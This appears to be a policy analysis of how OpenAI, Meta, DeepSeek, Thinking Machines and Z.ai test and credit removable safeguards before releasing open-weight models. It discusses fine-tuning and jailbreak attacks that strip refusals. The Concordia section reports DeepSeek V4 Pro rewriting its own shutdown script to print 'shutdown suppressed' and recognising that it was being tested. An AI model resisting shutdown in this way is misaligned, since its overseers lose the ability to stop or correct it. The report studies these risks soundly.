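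Under an exception for marginal risk, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To use the exception, OpenAI must conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) noted that the exception was a large change from the previous policy, under which OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

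That last condition could lead OpenAI to count removable safeguards in its decision again. Suppose a rival publishes a High model with weak refusals, and OpenAI responds with an open-weight model that has much better ones. OpenAI's safeguards would be more protective on release day, but an attacker could cheaply remove the safeguards from both models. For open weights, the condition is only meaningful if OpenAI compares the two models with their safeguards removed, which the framework does not explicitly require.

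### No new rule for open weights

OpenAI has since added a companion policy and announced changes to the framework, but neither settles whether removable safeguards count. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations, OpenAI says it chooses mitigations in light of a model's "release and distribution strategy" and will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. This wording allows OpenAI to discount removable safeguards but doesn't commit it to doing so.

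In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI suspected that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for better monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, but none specific to open weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 framework.

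The entries from late September to early November 2026 on OpenAI's *Release* page include several GPT-6 models but no open-weight successor to gpt-oss. Releasing a successor as capable as OpenAI's recent hosted models would be much harder to justify than releasing gpt-oss was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. If OpenAI wanted to publish Luna's weights, it could not repeat its argument for gpt-oss, because it already treated Luna as High before anyone fine-tuned the model to be more dangerous.

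## How has Meta credited mitigations in open releases?

OpenAI could publish gpt-oss without crediting refusals because the model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold without them. Meta's position is harder because it rated the first two versions of its Muse Spark model high risk in chemistry and biology before mitigations. It kept both on its own servers, then published the weights of the next version in October 2026. By then, Meta had also replaced a policy of not releasing high-risk models with one that lets it deploy them if the mitigations are good enough.

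### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) judged models by how much they would help with a "threat scenario", such as a small group with little skill completing the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Meta could release a moderate-risk model, which would give no significant help, but would not release a high-risk model, which would give significant help. A critical model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Meta would stop developing a critical model if it could not reduce the risk.

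Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced these rules on April 7, 2026. A model is now high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta may still deploy it after putting mitigations in place and checking that they reduce the risk to a moderate level.

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
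| Response to critical risk | Stop development if mitigation fails | Continue only with sufficient mitigations |
| When Meta assigns the rating | Unclear | Before mitigations |
| Attackers who fine-tune open weights | Absent from the main text | Meta "would" consider them |
| What counts as a new danger | Harm that existing tools can't cause | Harm that existing tools can't cause without general-purpose AI |

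The change in the first row is less of a loosening than it looks, because the old rule also told Meta's staff to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels" for a high-risk model. If they succeeded, the model would presumably have become moderate-risk, and Meta could have released it. The 2025 text doesn't make clear whether a rating describes a model before or after mitigation.

The 2026 framework is clearer. Meta typically rates the risk of a version tested "before safety mitigations have been applied", then assesses the residual risk separately. Outsiders can therefore see that Meta has credited a safeguard, even if they can't see how much credit it gave.

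Both frameworks have Meta assess residual risk in light of "the mitigations that have been implemented", which is a problem for open weights because anyone who downloads the model can remove its mitigations. The 2025 framework did little to fix this. Meta said that the planned form of release would affect which tests it ran, but it promised to test the robustness of mitigations only for models "not being considered for external release", whose safeguards outsiders have the fewest ways to attack. In 2026, Meta extended the promise to all models.

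The change in the last row of the table makes the framework stricter. The 2025 version covered only harms that nobody could already cause with "existing tools and resources", which could include rival AI models. A capable open model from another company might therefore have put a harm outside the framework's scope. In 2026, Meta limited the comparison to tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer has that effect.

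### Which mitigations outlast a download?

Meta gave four examples of mitigations in 2025, and they fare very differently once the weights are public.

The first mitigation is fine-tuning, which here presumably means training the model to behave safely. Its effects are part of the released weights, but further fine-tuning can cheaply undo them.

"Misuse filtering, response protocols" mostly depend on a host, so they do little about someone who runs a private copy.

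Sanctions screening and geographic blocking control who can get the model from an official source. They might help Meta comply with the law, and they could delay an attacker who has no other source. But a single permitted user can upload a copy elsewhere, where Meta can't control who downloads it.

The last example is staged release "to prepare the external ecosystem", the only one whose benefits a downloader can't undo. If Meta first gives a capable hacking model to software companies, they can use it to find and patch flaws, and those patches remain after the weights are released, even if someone strips the model's safeguards. Staged release helps much less against a biological threat, since there may be nothing comparable to patch in a few months. It also doesn't make the model less capable, so any credit for it should depend on how much defenders accomplished.

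In the 2026 framework, Meta describes several measures that would help defenders, including early access for major software providers and open-source projects. Most of its other cyber mitigations work only when a provider hosts the model: rate limits, identity checks, logging, abuse monitoring and classifiers that screen whole conversations. These are reasonable grounds for rating an API as lower risk, but they have no effect on a copy that someone runs on their own computer.

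### What happened with Llama

Meta's earlier open models, the Llama family, combined refusal training in the weights with separate tools that downloaders could choose to run. One, Llama Guard, classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Another, LlamaFirewall, screens inputs and audits the model's reasoning. In the 2026 framework, Meta calls LlamaFirewall a "system-level mitigation" against threats such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack the model.

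Optional tools don't stop a deliberate attacker, and Dombrowski and colleagues' tests of the Llama 3 models showed that the models' refusals did little more to stop one. If Meta had judged those models by their refusals, it would have relied on a safeguard that an attacker could remove very cheaply.

The 2025 framework would have allowed that. Meta said it would prepare the version it tested to account for "tools and scaffolding" that an attacker might add. Scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work. Testing this is sensible, but a model with better tools may still refuse to use them. The framework's main text mentions fine-tuning as a mitigation but doesn't discuss attackers who use fine-tuning to remove mitigations.

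### An attacker who keeps training

The 2026 framework describes tests much closer to those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. When Meta considers releasing a model's weights, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training", which means fine-tuning the model on the hazardous subject to estimate the most it could do. Meta may also test versions that were never trained to refuse. When it checks whether mitigations hold up, it "would additionally consider" attackers who can change an open model's behaviour through further training.

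Taken strictly, these commitments leave almost no room to credit a safeguard that sits in the weights. For an open release, the sum would be:

residual risk = risk of the fine-tuned model − credit for mitigations that survive fine-tuning

Refusals don't survive fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model's score already reflects any unlearning or data filtering that remains. The only mitigations left to credit are measures outside the model, such as the patches from a staged release. So for open weights, "deploy with mitigations" would in practice be fairly close to the old "do not release".

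But the framework also allows a looser reading, because its standard for accepting chemical and biological risk is mostly about refusals. Before deploying a model above moderate risk, Meta wants evidence that the model reliably refuses requests across the relevant threats, including under "typical adversarial attacks". Its example is BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse to give information that could support biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and 40% under attack. Meta says it may raise these thresholds where the form of deployment increases the risk.

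Whether a model passes then depends on what counts as a typical attack. A well-trained model can pass if the attacks are all clever prompts, but ordinary refusal training would probably fail if they include fine-tuning. After Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama models, the models declined fewer than 30% of a different set of dangerous biology requests. Meta promises to list and justify the attacks it uses in each model's safety report, so outsiders should at least be able to see how it interpreted "typical".

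Even the 40% figure makes more sense for a hosted model. A model can meet it while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60% of requests under attack. That might be tolerable if the host notices the attempts and bans the account, but nobody is watching for repeated attempts on a private machine.

The hacking rules are stricter about open weights. Meta commits to testing an open candidate after fine-tuning, starting with fairly simple challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't deploy it that way until it has run harder tests. Meta then rates the model high risk if, for example, it can break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. Good refusals don't improve the score because the tests measure what a modified model can do.

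### Muse Spark was high risk before mitigations

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under the new framework. It became the model behind Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, in April 2026 and was closed at the time. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the framework's standards apply equally to open models, models behind an API and closed models.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, rates Muse Spark high risk in chemistry and biology before mitigations. The rating is partly precautionary, since Meta says it could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to its threat scenarios. After mitigations, Meta rated the residual risk "moderate or lower" and considered the model acceptable for release in Meta AI.

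Three kinds of mitigation made up the difference:

- refusing dangerous requests
- detecting and deterring people who persistently try to misuse the model
- monitoring users' behaviour over long periods for signs of a threat

Only the refusals could come with published weights, and the figures for them may not apply to the weights alone. The deployed system refused 98.0% of BioTIER requests, but Meta measured this with its service's safeguards running, so the model alone may have refused fewer. When another AI system attacked Muse Spark over several turns of conversation, 44.6% of attacks on a general test of harmful requests succeeded. Human testers from outside the company also found a handful of working jailbreak prompts, and Meta blocked most of them in Meta AI before launch. If the weights had already been public, Meta could not have blocked those prompts in other people's copies.

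Some evidence in the same report supports a more relaxed view of an open release. Meta tested Muse Spark on "bottlenecks", difficulties that might stop someone carrying out an attack, and compared it with three unnamed open models.

| Test of bottlenecks | Muse Spark | Strongest open model | Other two open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 and 29.0 |
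| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 and 33.0 |

On these scores, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added some risk in chemistry and perhaps none in biology. A developer that considered only marginal risk might have released them without crediting any safeguard. That argument is harder to make under Meta's framework, which compares risks with those in a world without general-purpose AI.

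### "Unmitigated" can still mean trained to refuse

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, in Meta AI and through an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high-risk rating for chemistry and biology before mitigations, and adds that Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity. The model solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test on its first try, up from 65.4% for the original Muse Spark, but fewer than 1% of the tasks in two harder tests.

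Meta again put the residual risk at "moderate or lower" and again relied partly on monitoring users. It describes the mitigations as "tailored to the API deployment context", so the risk rating applies to the API and doesn't automatically extend to downloadable weights.

The report also shows how easily the test objects get mixed up. Meta names three configurations of the model:

- Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta describes as "unmitigated"
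- Muse Spark 1.1 System, which adds the safeguards on Meta's servers
- Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful, which never went through refusal training

Meta calls the first of these "unmitigated" because the server filters are off, but the model still has its refusal training. Only the Helpful version is unmitigated in the sense that matters for open weights. DeepSeek's rule about testing without server guardrails also leaves refusal training in place. Meta partly corrects for refusals by dropping refused answers before it scores a test, so they don't count as ignorance. But if the model refuses the most dangerous questions, the score covers only the milder ones.

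The Helpful version is good evidence of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Meta treats it as an upper bound, which seems too strong for an open release, because an attacker could train the model further in a hazardous subject. Meta had less reason to worry about that for the API. The 2026 framework calls for the extra training only when Meta might release a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it.

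### The weights came out in October

On October 15, Meta published Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It was Meta's second open Muse model, after Muse Glimmer. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) lists Glimmer at 30 billion parameters and Muse Spark Open at 816 billion. A model as small as Glimmer might stay below high risk without any safeguards, in which case Meta would have had no mitigations to credit. That is harder to assume about Muse Spark Open, which succeeds Muse Spark 1.1.

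Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in three short paragraphs. Meta says it gave the model "additional safety post-training" because open weights "carry their own considerations", and that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", referring to what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

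Meta did not explain in the announcement how a model from this family met the thresholds. It may have rated version 1.2 below high risk before mitigations, perhaps because it had removed hazardous material from the training data. It may have tested the new safety training and found that fine-tuning did not remove it. Or it may have measured refusals on the model as released and counted them toward meeting the thresholds. The thresholds could also have changed along with the framework's name.

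Some of these explanations are much more reassuring than others. A low rating before mitigations would put Meta in roughly the position OpenAI was in with gpt-oss. Safety training that withstood a serious attack would be a notable technical achievement, given how quickly outside testers have broken published defences. Giving credit for ordinary refusals would be a mistake. Meta's wording suggests it gave safeguards some credit, since it presents the extra training as its response to the special risks of open weights. But developers often add safety training for the sake of ordinary users, and Meta may have decided on other grounds that the release was safe.

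Meta's announcement does not give the model's risk rating before mitigations or its scores on dangerous tasks after hostile fine-tuning, which together would largely answer the question. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says that a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

That timing is itself a problem. In the 2026 framework, Meta promised a report on each open or closed release "in a timely manner", and a prompt update when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. A report that follows the weights by a few weeks might satisfy both promises. Critics who find a flaw in a late report can still persuade a company to restrict access to a hosted model, but Meta can't recall downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open, so critics could only persuade it to improve later releases.

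### Easy to run, and easy to change

Muse Spark Open also weakens a common reassurance that very large models have to run in commercial data centres, where an operator can step in. Meta promotes it as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small company or criminal group could afford that equipment, though it would be expensive for a hobbyist. Others have begun to repackage the model, including Unsloth, whose *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a compressed copy on Hugging Face that users can download and start with one command if their computer is powerful enough.

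Fine-tuning a model takes far more computing power than running it, so removing the safeguards this way would probably require rented processors. Meta invites developers to customise the model and has, for good reasons, made the software side easier. PyTorch describes support for both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Public tools may not match the ones OpenAI used on gpt-oss, but each improvement to them makes that kind of attack possible for more people.

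Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so honest customers could damage the safeguards by accident. Meta should account for ordinary customisation as well as deliberate attacks when deciding how much credit to give the refusals in Muse Spark Open.

### Meta's case for wide access

Wallace and colleagues complain that developers mostly report how often the released version of a model refuses requests. This criticism clearly applies to an announcement that offers "strong safeguards" as evidence, but it may not apply to Meta's whole assessment, because the 2026 framework calls for tests of fine-tuned versions.

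Meta's public defence of open release is mostly about its benefits. In the framework, Meta argues that publishing weights lets outsiders inspect a model and check the company's claims about it. That is true, and researchers could use the weights of Muse Spark Open to test how long its safety training lasts. But they can only do so after the release, when their results can no longer affect the decision to release it.

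In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make AI safe. People who share that view might accept a more dangerous open model to keep a few institutions from controlling AI. They could support its release while giving its refusals no credit, since their argument doesn't depend on the refusals lasting. But they would then have to weigh the benefits of release against the risk of the model with its refusals removed, and for that they would need Meta to publish its estimate of that risk.

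## What do other open-weight developers test and credit?

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the model's safeguards and retrained it as a test. Meta has not yet shown whether it did the same with Muse Spark Open. Of the other developers, Thinking Machines comes closest to OpenAI's approach. DeepSeek has a new written policy, but its strictness depends on what the company counts as a guardrail. Z.ai delayed a release for extra safety testing, but two of the three safeguards it described work only when the model runs on a host's servers.

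### DeepSeek decides on the weights separately

DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloads. Its policy of December 3, 2026 requires separate approval for each. A model cleared for the website and API does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is a sensible starting point because a safeguard can deserve credit in one decision but not the other.

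程 reports that DeepSeek first evaluates what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the mitigations available in the relevant channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Safeguards get credit in the last step, and because that step is limited to one channel, server filters don't count in a decision about releasing weights.

Asking what a model is inclined to do is less useful when its weights are open. According to 刘, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. That distinction matters for the risk that a model acts against its operator's wishes. For deliberate misuse, though, the relevant tendency is mostly refusal, which an attacker can change by fine-tuning.

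DeepSeek then assigns one of its three tiers in each risk area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still be L3 for cyberattacks.

The tiers depend on comparisons with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, which both change over time. If closed models improve over the next six months, a model that would be L3 today could become L2 without getting any safer. Each open release that beats the previous best also raises the threshold below which DeepSeek's next model counts as L1. DeepSeek limits the effect of these shifts in two ways. It compares L2 and L3 models with red lines, which are outcomes it considers unacceptable whatever other companies have released, and it requires risk estimates to cover a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk. But the shifts matter most for L1 models, because they need only pass the ordinary safety assessment.

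### Does "guardrail-free" include refusals?

When DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests the model without the external guardrails it uses on its own service. The tested model still has its built-in safeguards, including refusal training. DeepSeek's policy describes these as a separate layer of protection, which the company builds by filtering the pretraining data and then using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

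Press accounts describe DeepSeek removing only the second layer. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) refers to tests "without service-level safeguards", and ChinaTechNews writes that DeepSeek will strip away "those external guardrails". Neither mentions testing a version that never had refusal training, or one fine-tuned by testers to comply. The refusals probably stay in place, though DeepSeek may do more than these accounts describe.

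Whether DeepSeek tests a model with or without its refusals could change the model's tier. In the invented case, the new model scores 6 on the biology tasks with its refusals and 41 without them. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40. If DeepSeek tested the version with refusals, the new model would be L1 and could be released after a routine assessment. If it tested the version without them, the model would be L2 and would need a red-line analysis, strict mitigations and the ethics committee's approval. DeepSeek could reduce the problem by using questions too harmless for the model to refuse, or by dropping refused answers from the score, as Meta does. It would also have to treat the reference model the same way.

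For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to mitigations that still work after release. This is a good principle and the closest the policy comes to a rule about credit, but it is also ambiguous. Refusal training still works after release for users who leave it alone, so it qualifies if a mitigation only has to come with the download. If a mitigation has to survive a hostile user, the rule favours thorough data filtering, and refusal training would get almost no credit. The rule is also only a preference, so DeepSeek could still credit weaker mitigations after putting the better ones in place.

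DeepSeek's measures specific to open releases are mostly documents: a model card, sometimes a technical report, and licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms in the policy. These can help an honest company deploy the model safely, but they don't stop an attacker. DeepSeek also releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't forbid any particular use, so any restrictions would have to come from separate terms.

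### The margin at L3

For an L3 model, the amount of credit could decide the outcome. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin:

safety margin = red line − residual risk = red line − inherent risk + credit

Every point of credit adds a point of margin. If the red line in the invented case were 45, the model would have a margin of 4 without its refusals and 39 with them. An assessor could call a margin of 39 comfortable, although someone could remove most of it in a few minutes with free software.

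Outsiders may not be able to tell which margin DeepSeek used. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the required records as traceable but internal. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses. METR had much the same problem with OpenAI's unpublished thresholds.

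The policy includes some internal checks. L2 and L3 releases need approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, though the committee can invite outside experts. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 魏 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*. After removing a capability, it would need to fine-tune the model again to check that the capability was gone and not just suppressed.

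Future model cards should make the policy easier to judge. According to 程, DeepSeek must confirm in each card that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for release. Reporting hazardous-task scores for a version trained to comply would largely clarify what DeepSeek means by "guardrail-free".

### What did Concordia find in DeepSeek-V4-Pro?

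About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how much DeepSeek's filters contribute to safety by testing the model with and without them. DeepSeek commissioned the work from Concordia, a Beijing organisation, but the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

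The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. Given these results, it would probably be L1 under the new policy, and DeepSeek could justify publishing it without crediting any safeguard. However, the comparison is with the best models as of November. DeepSeek released the model on August 13, two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, when the strongest open-weight model may have been easier to beat.

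The result that drew the most attention came from a test of whether the model would interfere with a script in its working environment that would shut it down when it finished a task. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to prevent this in 40% of relevant cases without the filters and 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

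The filters therefore prevented about 70% of the tampering. DeepSeek could reasonably credit that reduction when assessing its service, but not when assessing the weights, because the filters aren't released with them.

Neither rate reliably predicts how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and advises caution with the shutdown results. According to Faisal, 80% of the unfiltered runs showed such signs, and the public summary doesn't give the number of cases. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or treat the script as a puzzle to solve. The gap between 40% and 12% is better evidence than either figure alone, provided the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions.

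Shutdown tampering also differs from misuse because a company that downloads the model to automate office work presumably wants to be able to turn it off, so it has no reason to remove training that makes the model accept shutdown. That training could deserve some credit as protection against accidents, even though an attacker could undo it. It would still have to survive the company's own fine-tuning, which can unintentionally weaken safety training. DeepSeek's filters would deserve no credit unless the company using the model built or installed something similar.

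But when Concordia attacked the model with jailbreak prompts that adapted to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. The filters improved the model's resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, so the most protection is lost in biology.

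Even the unfiltered scores probably make the weights look safer than they are. Concordia based its conclusions on black-box API tests, in which testers can send prompts but can't change the model. "Without guardrails" here means a model that still has its refusal training, as it apparently does in DeepSeek's policy. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually recovered far more from a protected model than prompts did, so a tester who modified the weights would probably get worse behaviour than Concordia saw.

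### Thinking Machines assumed that refusals would not last

Thinking Machines assessed Inkling through internal tests, tests by outside organisations, and tests of variants trained to comply.

Thinking Machines' internal tests covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. For weapons and hacking, the company tested what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. In the multimodal tests, it paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, which can show whether a model refuses too much as well as too little. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

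Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling, each for a different purpose:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on how the model should behave.
- Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, whose researchers had measured the safety gap in Llama and Qwen, tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
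- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being in a test.

The safeguards in the released model matter for some of these risks. A teenager in distress who uses an app built on Inkling is not going to fine-tune the model first, so Handshake AI's results on the model as released are good evidence about that teenager's safety. But a person who wants a nerve agent has a strong reason to use a modified copy. Combining both kinds of result into one safety score would hide this difference.

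Thinking Machines based its decision on marginal risk, but did not rely on similar test scores alone. It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, or how easy it is to customise and run, would make harmful capability easier to use. That seems right, since a model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment may help a novice more than a text-only model with the same biology score.

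Neither Inkling nor the smaller Inkling-Small is among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines could conclude that the release was acceptable without giving refusals any credit. The decision will be harder for a model that, once its refusals are removed, is more dangerous than existing open ones. For such a model, the company proposes to widen access in stages, using options such as a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It is also studying whether data filtering or later training can reduce dangerous capabilities, but it calls this an open research question and doesn't yet rely on it.

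### Z.ai waited two weeks

Z.ai had a harder decision with GLM-5.3, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Z.ai introduced it on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. The company said the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws, and it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned release date and published the weights on August 28.

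According to the model card, the model's hacking skills grew faster than expected, with the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", where an attacker turns a flaw into a working attack. The model scored about 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, and more than twice as high on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them.

Z.ai described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The first two need a host to run them, so only the training comes with the weights. That training was weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.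 The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that restricts access to its own strongest hacking models, which is a reason to judge their conclusion separately from their measurements. They conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking capability available to criminals. Better refusals would have stopped some casual users. But within about a month a startup was offering a version of the model with no refusals, and it could probably have removed stronger ones nearly as easily. Most of the added danger came from publishing a model this capable, whether or not it refused at first.

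The licence does little to stop attackers either. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. The review might improve safety at large cloud companies, but a criminal group running its own copy wouldn't need one even if it obeyed the licence.

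The delay could have had a more lasting benefit if it gave defenders time to fix software flaws before the public release. IT之家 reports that Z.ai used it for two additional weeks of safety evaluation, and Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners had access to the model before the general public. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with similar early access, to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But two weeks is very little time to fix each flaw and install the fixes.

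### Z.ai's later framework sets a higher standard

In November, Z.ai and Concordia published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which would give removable safeguards almost no weight in a full open release. Under the framework, developers should assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning, rather than what the released model does. A model belongs in the green zone, where full release is acceptable, only if the risk is also acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. A yellow-zone model should have a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model should not be released until the developer reassesses it.

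These recommendations don't describe how Z.ai tested GLM-5.3. The framework cites the model as an example of staged release, but by the end of the staging anyone could download it. A model can move from yellow to green only if its fine-tuned versions turn out to be less dangerous than its developer feared or society has become better able to withstand them, not just because two weeks have passed.

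The framework also suggests setting the danger threshold at a lower level of released capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. This is a cruder way to account for removable safeguards, because it lowers the threshold instead of correcting the capability score. It works only if the safety gap is about the same for every model, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap varies widely. Measuring what fine-tuning can extract, as the framework also instructs, is therefore better.

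### Comparing the developers

The table shows what each developer tested and credited. "Unclear" means that the company's announcement or accounts of its policy don't settle the point. "Not checked" applies to four other families of open-weight models and does not indicate whether their developers ran such tests.

| Developer and model | Version tested | Safeguards stripped? | Mitigations credited | Baseline |
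|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Fine-tuned for biology and hacking, with web search | Yes | None needed beyond the lower score | OpenAI's High threshold, o3 and three open-weight models |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Unclear | Unclear, though Meta's framework calls for fine-tuning | Unclear, possibly extra safety training | Meta's own thresholds |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | As released, and variants trained to comply | Yes | None for refusals | Existing open-weight models |
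| DeepSeek, policy for future models | Without server filters | Filters yes, refusals unclear | Preference for those that still work after release | Strongest open-weight model, leading closed models and red lines |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro (tested by Concordia) | Through an API, with and without filters | Filters only | Not a release decision | Earlier DeepSeek model and three rivals |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | With and without the cut to security training | No published attempt to reverse the cut | The cut, through a lower score | Other open-weight models |
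| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but Z.ai cited refusal training, screening and monitoring | Unclear for the decision; the model card compares it with GLM-5.2 and closed models |
| Google, Gemma | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon, Ergo | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
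| NVIDIA, Nemotron | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Thinking Machines and OpenAI have the clearest answers, but both published models they judged acceptable even without refusals. None of these cases shows a developer removing a model's safeguards, finding it too dangerous and then withholding the weights. Companies may have made such decisions privately, since they have little reason to announce a model they won't publish.

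The developers' baselines also differ enough to change the verdict on the same model. GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which would point to L3 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's policy. But it trailed both at exploiting flaws, which would point to L2. DeepSeek's assessors would have to decide which skill mattered more before considering safeguards.

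Thinking Machines' standard would be harder for GLM-5.3 to meet. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, assessed GLM-5.3 in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A developer that compared it only with existing open models would therefore have had good reason to hold it back, while one that compared it with the best closed models could have concluded that releasing it added little.

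## What do regulators, institutes and researchers propose?

Developers mostly choose their own tests and baselines, so one company could release a model that another would withhold. Outside rules could make these decisions more consistent. The European Union has gone furthest, with a voluntary code in which it asks developers of the most advanced models to assess versions with few or no safeguards and to make sure their safeguards can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute and Casper and colleagues also want developers to test modified weights, but they don't specify how strong the attack should be or which result should stop a release. Several other proposals don't specify which version of a model to test.

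### What EU law already requires

The EU's binding AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

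Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the EU AI Act's safety duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes an exemption for free, open-source models, but it covers only documentation requirements and only models that pose no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

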